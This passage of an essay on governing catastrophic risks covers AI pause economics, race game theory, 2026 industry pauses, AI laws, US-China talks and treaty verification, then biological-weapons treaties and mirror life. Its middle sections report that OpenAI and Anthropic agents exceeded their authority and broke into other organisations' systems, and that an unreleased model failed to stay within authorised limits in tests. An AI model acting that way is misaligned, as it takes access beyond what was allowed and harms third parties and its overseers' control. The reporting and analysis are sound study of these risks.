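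Taking the computing power from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate but exposes people to each model for longer. It also delays the finished system and its services. Gan finds that it is better to take the computing power from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing power once development finished, because they would then lose a great deal from a delay. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

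The answer also depends on research's current share of computing power, because a small cut causes little delay if that share is large. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. From those figures, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source of computing power for safety work. In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing power.

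### When a pause only prolongs the danger

A pause stops transition risk for as long as it lasts, but state risk continues because the existing models are still in use. In the simplest version of Gan's model, development continues after the pause exactly as it would have done without one. The amount of hazard that one more month of waiting removes is then approximately

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state risk of the current model. At the beginning of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

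A pause can also come too late. Near the end of the scenario, the current model is already very dangerous, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. At the usual rate of safety research, waiting starts to do more harm than good about two months before development finishes. If the company uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, it learns half as fast, and the turning point comes about a month earlier. These dates assume that the danger ends when development does; if the danger continued, late safety research would have more of it left to reduce.

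The AI Futures Project would prefer extra time late in development. It argues that AI systems will by then be capable enough to help with alignment and governance, so each month will be more useful. Gan's scenario favours pausing at the start because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results never become outdated. When Gan tests a case in which productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves to about the ninth month. The difference is small, since the pause reduces the risk from 75% to 27% instead of 30%. Waiting therefore gains little in that case, and a regulator who waits too long could miss the chance to pause.

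Permanently slowing development, like a useless pause, can raise the probability of catastrophe. In one version, the regulator reserves so much computing power for customers and safety that capability research gets only 7.7%, and development takes 30 months. If the safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to use older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because that slows progress most near the end, when state risk is highest.

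If companies keep installing chips during a pause, they can develop AI faster afterwards and spend less time at each dangerous level of capability. For this reason, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario would reduce the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learned anything. However, this result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could collapse and companies would suddenly turn a large stock of unused chips to capability research. If speed adds danger of its own, as in the version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with ζ above 1, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit.

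### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Time gives researchers a chance to make AI safer, and it can also help people find out how dangerous a technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning this. People learn by doing when they expand a technology and watch what happens, and they learn by waiting when evidence appears over time without further expansion. Learning by doing is risky because the expansion may be irreversible, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits.

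Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of being safe, which would bring society a benefit of 1 a year, and a 5% chance of being harmful, which would bring a loss of 10 a year. Expanding it now is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 a year on average, or 2.25 over five years. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe, society could expand it only if it were, and the remaining four years would be worth 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 on average, so waiting is clearly better. If only expansion could reveal this, society would learn nothing by waiting a year and would lose 0.45 on average.

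A company may choose differently from society because it does not bear all the harm. If it bears only a fifth, expanding now is worth 4.25 to the company over five years and waiting is worth 3.8, so it expands even though society would prefer to wait. A regulator can prevent this with a limit, but the company probably knows more about the technology, and the regulator cannot be sure how the company weighs profit against harm.

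Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum level for the technology at each date, and the company may choose any level up to it without penalty. As new evidence arrives, the regulator decides how far to raise the maximum.

They set the maximum at what the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and used everything it knew. No policy can guarantee a better result, because the company might know nothing more than the regulator. They also prove that a better-informed company cannot make the result worse. The company is more eager to expand than society is, so if it stays below the maximum, it must see some advantage in caution, such as being able to stop if bad news arrives. Society has at least as much reason to want that caution.

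The speed limit has another advantage over other policies with the same guarantee, because the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change might rush or delay to influence them.

The guarantee covers the worst case for what the company knows and wants, but not for the technology itself, because the regulator still needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. If that estimate is badly wrong, the regulator will set the limit in the wrong place. Learning by doing, like learning from a crisis, also works only if people survive any harm that occurs along the way.

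In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because larger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This is a fair example of learning by doing. But that July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

They also consider buying time to make a technology safer. In this version, a harmful technology can become harmless as researchers develop safeguards and governments build institutions, but this takes longer the further the technology has already expanded. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, and the regulator has an additional reason to set it low at first. The right starting limit depends on how quickly the safeguards arrive. For AI, that is the same unknown as Gan's safety productivity,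 so a regulator would have to set the first limit by judgement.

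## Whether rival developers and states will hold back

A speed limit binds only the companies a regulator can reach, and anyone who slows down must consider what rivals will do in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes this problem as a game in which two countries can each pause or continue AI development. The same reasoning applies to two companies. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A receives and the second what B receives.

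| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A and B both prefer joint caution (2.5 each) to a race (1.0 each). But A does better by advancing whether B holds back (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). B reasons in the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

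The numbers come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one develops AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

joint caution = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

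advancing alone = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

racing = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

waiting while the rival advances = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for what values to assign to survival and control, yet the dilemma depends on them. Suppose survival were worth 4 and control 1. If its rival held back, a country would score 3.85 by holding back too and 3.2 by advancing. If its rival advanced, it would score 3.0 by holding back and 1.9 by advancing too. Each country would then hold back whatever the other did.

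Beliefs about the danger matter too. Suppose both countries keep Gan's original values but think even a lone developer has a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe. Advancing alone is then worth 2.45, slightly less than joint caution. Each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, but would still race if the other raced. Awareness can therefore turn a conflict of interest into a problem of trust, provided each side knows the other is also afraid.

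In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the premise that racing is each side's best choice. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Their argument should persuade leaders who accept their view of the danger, but a leader who puts the risk at 2% is still in the prisoner's dilemma.

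### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

Besides deciding whether to stop, developers can usually choose how much safety to give up to go faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this second choice for competing teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

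A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have enmity 1 and µ = 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. If each knows only its own capability, it does best to choose a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team then chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

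If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that it leads by only 0.3. In general,

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

so it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the weaker team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The chance of disaster is now 70%. The same team wins in all three cases, and the extra knowledge has only made its victory more dangerous.

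Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes a large risk if a rival is close behind. The last row is an exception because public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if skill matters little and the teams are not bitter enemies, though ignorance is still safest.

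In this model, awareness of the danger does not prevent the race, since every team knows exactly how likely a disaster is and races anyway. Reducing enmity between the teams always helps, and reducing the number of teams helps in most cases.

The model does not justify secrecy in general, because its teams learn about each other's capabilities but cannot make or verify an agreement. An inspector's confirmation that a rival has stopped is more useful than knowledge of the rival's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy can make trust harder to build. But AI companies commonly publish benchmark scores when they release new systems, and without an agreement this brings the industry closer to the public case, in which teams know each other's capabilities.

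*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides similar evidence. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of maximum risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing a game have less to lose than a company or a government, so the experiment is better evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe development than of how often real developers would choose it.

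Developers may also disagree in good faith about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. A 2020 survey cited in the paper counted 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, although only a few developers today have the computing power to lead.

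### What the best-informed people did in 2026

Few people know more about the danger than the staff of the leading AI companies, so if awareness leads to restraint, they should be among the most likely to hold back.

Several companies had already written down when they would hold back. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar exception, which allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both exceptions follow the logic of the payoff table, since a company that pauses alone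 gives up its position without stopping the race.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

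John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could help if companies fear the danger but are unsure whether their rivals do. It would help less if companies would still gain by breaking an agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic say their AI agents exceeded their authority several times in 2026 and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments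 for several weeks.

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. The company restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Nine days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who leads a rival company, replied that "Dario is right". Evaluators can expose a danger, but their presence does not by itself slow a company down, and Amodei wanted any slowdown to be coordinated.

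By 25 September, after more incidents, OpenAI had gone further and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exemptions. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

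### Two readings of the pauses

On a hopeful reading, this is what awareness should produce. Companies stopped valuable work before any catastrophe, though no law required it. OpenAI withheld a new product because of a test result, rather than waiting for that particular model to do harm outside the company. The second pause had no fixed end, so it exposed OpenAI to a greater loss than the first.

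A less hopeful reading is that companies hold back after incidents, and only while doing so loses them little ground. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks the best models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, a company that fell two weeks behind would lose about 8% in task length, which is much easier to accept than losing a year's lead. Months before the summer's incidents, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, at a time when keeping it might have put the company at a disadvantage.

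Self-interest can also explain a pause after an incident. A company whose agents attack other organisations may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. Restraint for these reasons still makes people safer, but it depends on the developer facing consequences for the harm. It would be weaker if outsiders could not see the danger, or if the first serious accident left no one alive to sue.

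The events of 2026 fit the second reading better overall, although the shelved release is evidence for the first. A clearer test would be whether a company, without any recent incident, held back long enough to lose its lead while its rivals continued. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic do not meet that standard.

### What the law requires

A binding rule can solve the problem among companies that answer to the same government. In Gan's payoff table, a penalty of 0.8 for advancing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. This is one reason a company that wants to be careful might ask for regulation, as OpenAI did in September when it called for mandatory national safety rules. Established companies may also like rules that burden newcomers.

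The main rules so far require information and precautions but do not limit the speed of development. The table compares the time each law took to become enforceable with the AI Security Institute's 4.2-month doubling time, assuming this pace held throughout.

| Rule | Main duties | Whom it binds | Adopted | Enforceable from | Growth in task length in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Companies that offer these models in the EU | 2024 | August 2026 | About 50-fold |
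| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Large frontier developers | September 2025 | January 2026 | Less than 2-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 7-fold |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six companies that signed | September 2026 | Never, because it is voluntary | Not applicable |

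Task length does not measure danger, but OpenAI's cyber ratings show a similar gap. OpenAI first treated a newly released model as High in February 2026 and placed one at Critical seven months later, in September. That is less time than the year between the signing of New York's law and the date it takes effect.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the authorities in the table. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, roughly OpenAI's annual rate at the end of 2025, the maximum fine would be $600 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

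Withdrawing a model from the market also does little about accidents that happen before its release. Several of the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause happened during training or testing, before customers could use the models. Safety frameworks and incident reports can cover these stages, but the American state laws let the companies decide most of what their frameworks contain.

The White House accord covers some internal work and includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment, which may be enough to persuade it to hire an auditor but probably not to give up a lead over its rivals.

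### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes any restraint that might make the United States lose its advantage. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good", though he added that people must watch it carefully. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. On this view, delay postpones large benefits and may let worse actors control the technology.

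After Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested instead that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies know their products well, and a general slowdown would also hold back models that cause no problems. But Meta's caution does not protect anyone from another company's model, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that companies will be least cautious when a rival is close.

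Gan's simulations give the geopolitical argument some support. They take the scenario in which full-speed development by the leading country carries a 75% risk and add a follower six months behind. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the risk from its own AI to 65% but raises the global risk to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower's less careful programme time to catch up.

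A pause at the beginning does much better. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy. For constant speeds, the formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops.

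If the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, the global risk falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a pause of the same length by both countries. A leader could therefore reduce the risk a great deal on its own, as long as its lead is as large as Gan assumes. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months.

These favourable figures also assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. If the follower's development remains dangerous, the leader's pause reduces the global risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves it at 79%, compared with 7% under the favourable assumption. The leader's safety research is then of limited use unless the follower adopts it or does as much of its own.

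### Talks between the United States and China

Such cooperation has barely begun. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments planned another exchange for November.

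Early that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

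Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi appealed more generally for AI to be kept under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

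A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, and regular meetings might build some trust. But these agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

The countries also disagree about export controls and who should make the rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a group led by Chinese and British researchers criticises export controls and proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make American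 support for such a system unlikely.

### What inspectors would have to see

If the two governments agreed to hold back, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors would need to check different things depending on the rule. In a complete pause, they must confirm that nobody is using computing power to train or improve models. If companies may continue some research, inspectors must distinguish it from the banned work, even though both use the same chips. If research must rely on an older model, inspectors need to know which model the researchers are using, as Gan explains in the study of risk ceilings.

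Most proposals start with computing hardware. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require each country to declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly proposes that a country show that permitted activities account for all its large-scale AI computing. It favours this over tracking electricity or algorithms because it should be less intrusive. But this accounting is complete only if inspectors can also find undeclared data centres.

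Detecting a violation is useful only if the other country can still respond. Gan calculates how much monitoring this requires, using the payoffs from the beginning of this section. A country that secretly advances receives 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other country discovers it in time and resumes development. Honest restraint pays 2.5. For cheating to be unattractive, the chance of discovery must therefore be at least

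(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

If inspectors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which a response would still work, then

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With a window of 12 months, m must be about 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, so even fairly weak monitoring can deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, this would cost each country 5.2, which is more than the 1.5 each gains by cooperating instead of racing.

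The window also shrinks during the pause. Both countries continue to install chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. The follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A shorter window requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than either country gains from cooperating, and the agreement would no longer be worth keeping, even though neither country had broken it and the visible gap between them had not changed.

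| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The other country needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

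The dates depend on invented payoffs, so they do not predict how long a treaty would last. The example is more useful for showing that a pause needs stricter monitoring as it continues, unless it also limits the growth of computing power. The last row is a particular concern if China catches up in chips, because cheating would then succeed too quickly for the example's monitoring budget. Cheaper inspections could still make an agreement possible.

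Gan may overestimate what a cheater can gain. In the simulation, a follower that secretly advances from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the cheater can use it for military or political advantage before the other side recovers.

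However, the threat to resume development has to be believable. If leaders believed that racing carried an 80% risk, as in Gan's main scenario, they would rather let a cheater continue than join the race. The cheater would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The fear of catastrophe that makes governments want an agreement can therefore also make them less able to enforce it. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after about six months.

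The calculation also leaves out the risk that inspections meant to show a country is complying will reveal its military or commercial secrets. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman suggesting that this is one reason arms control is rare. For AI, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing what it is used for. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He also recommends building an incomplete inspection system now, so that governments can close its gaps quickly if they later find the political will.

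## Engineered pandemics

A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than an AI agreement would be, because training a leading model takes a data centre full of scarce chips, while making a biological weapon takes much less. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for an attack, and because pathogens multiply, a small hidden sample can replace a stockpile that inspectors have destroyed. People who work on biosecurity therefore rely on several imperfect layers of protection, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss. These are treaties, oversight of research, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and finally masks, clean air and vaccines.

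### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Almost every country has joined. Because medicine needs many of the same microbes, the convention lets countries keep dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful uses, in amounts those uses justify.

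The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

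In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the real cause and said so the following year, but they had no right to visit the plant. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992 and ordered it to stop, twenty years after Moscow had signed the treaty banning such weapons. Foreign inspectors have never seen the main military laboratories, so outsiders cannot be sure how completely it ended.

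Soviet military scientists prepared smallpox as a weapon even though Soviet doctors had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated it. The scientists understood the danger, which was why the virus interested them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the convention gave Soviet officials no way to check. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and also removed one of the reasons for it.

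The convention has still done some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports on the current talks, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over the past half-century. It is hard to tell how large a part it played, because armies also have practical reasons to avoid weapons that are slow, difficult to aim, and may infect the side that uses them.

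In the 1990s, governments tried to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 is trying again. By late August 2026 its delegates had agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, at least informally. But the group works by consensus, so any country can block the result. Russia and Iran have raised objections, and the United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification. Even an agreed report would mostly start further discussion of verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. The next review conference is in 2027, and the one after that is not until 2032.

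### Oversight of research

The convention binds governments, but a scientist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it answers mainly to an employer and a funder. In July 2026 the American government tightened the rules for both. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Borderline projects need approval from an independent review body, and a researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

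The earlier rules relied mainly on a list of known pathogens. The new rules are based on what an experiment might produce, whatever organism it starts from, so they can cover unlisted dangers. However, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that scientists may still use computers to design new biological agents, provided no foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The policy applies once they propose to make such an agent. A group of federal agencies will monitor research that combines biology with AI.

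Oversight of this kind mostly stops accidents and recklessness. It does little about people who hide their work, and how much of it applies depends on who funds the research. Legis1 (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity beyond its programme for listed pathogens and toxins. A company that takes no federal money can therefore avoid much of the new policy.

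### Mirror life

Biologists warned about mirror bacteria well before anyone could make them. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 Adamala and colleagues estimated in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the capability was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

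Living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might go unrecognised by the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and by the immune systems of people, animals and plants. It would find less food than natural bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and experts think these would be enough for it to grow. If a strain escaped, it could cause lethal infections in many species and spread with little to stop it.

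*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium, but finds weaker evidence that one would evade immune systems. Some researchers point out that the sugars that help immune systems recognise invaders already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test this, and believes they could do so without bringing the creation of a mirror organism any closer. The hosts of a 2026 conference on the subject concede in The Straits Times (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*) that nobody can confirm how a mirror organism would behave in the wild without creating one.

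A group of scientists warned of the danger of mirror life in 1992, but with little effect. In 2010 the biologist George Church told a journalist that mirror pathogens could not infect people, according to the online essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. Opinion changed when scientists studied the consequences in detail. Most of them began as sceptics, and some had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Several gave up that goal, and Church signed the 2024 warning.

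Funders and governments then moved fairly quickly by the standards of earlier cases:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Several American funders refuse to support work aimed at mirror life |
| 2025 | Britain's public research funder adds mirror biology to its guidance on misuse, without a ban |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's bioethics committee recommends a precautionary global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommend a global forum on governance |
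| July 2026 | The United States prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms |

The American prohibition takes up one footnote in the policy on gain-of-function research. The virologist Wain-Hobson singles out this footnote for praise in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. No binding rule applies worldwide, and many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded scientists.

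Restraint has required little sacrifice so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts warned about them and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria do not exist and appear to offer almost no benefit. In Gan's payoff table for AI, a country was tempted to advance alone because it would control a valuable technology. A government that believes the warning about mirror life has no such temptation, since the organism would threaten its own people too.

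Scientists find it harder to agree on limits for the earlier steps towards a mirror cell, and they have not settled where to draw the line. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such molecules easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror organism. Banning mirror ribosomes would mean giving up that easier production. Fady would rather nobody built one, while others think it would be acceptable outside a living cell.

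Rules for honest researchers also don't cover people who want to do harm. Issues' *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* raises this objection to proposals for scientists to stop and deliberate at certain points. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think someone might build a mirror organism because they reject the warnings, trust their own containment or expect to control it as a weapon. They want prevention in place before the first one exists, because defence might become impossible after that.

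Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to avoid statements that could start a competition. The Soviet programme supports that advice, given what Alibek believed about the Americans. Mirror life may also be closer than scientists assumed in 2024. In 2026 researchers in Minnesota built a synthetic cell from non-living parts that could grow and divide for a few generations. Building a mirror cell would take similar skills, although the synthetic cell is not mirror life, or even alive in the usual sense.

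### What a warning can give away

A public warning about a weapon also reaches people who might want to use it. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

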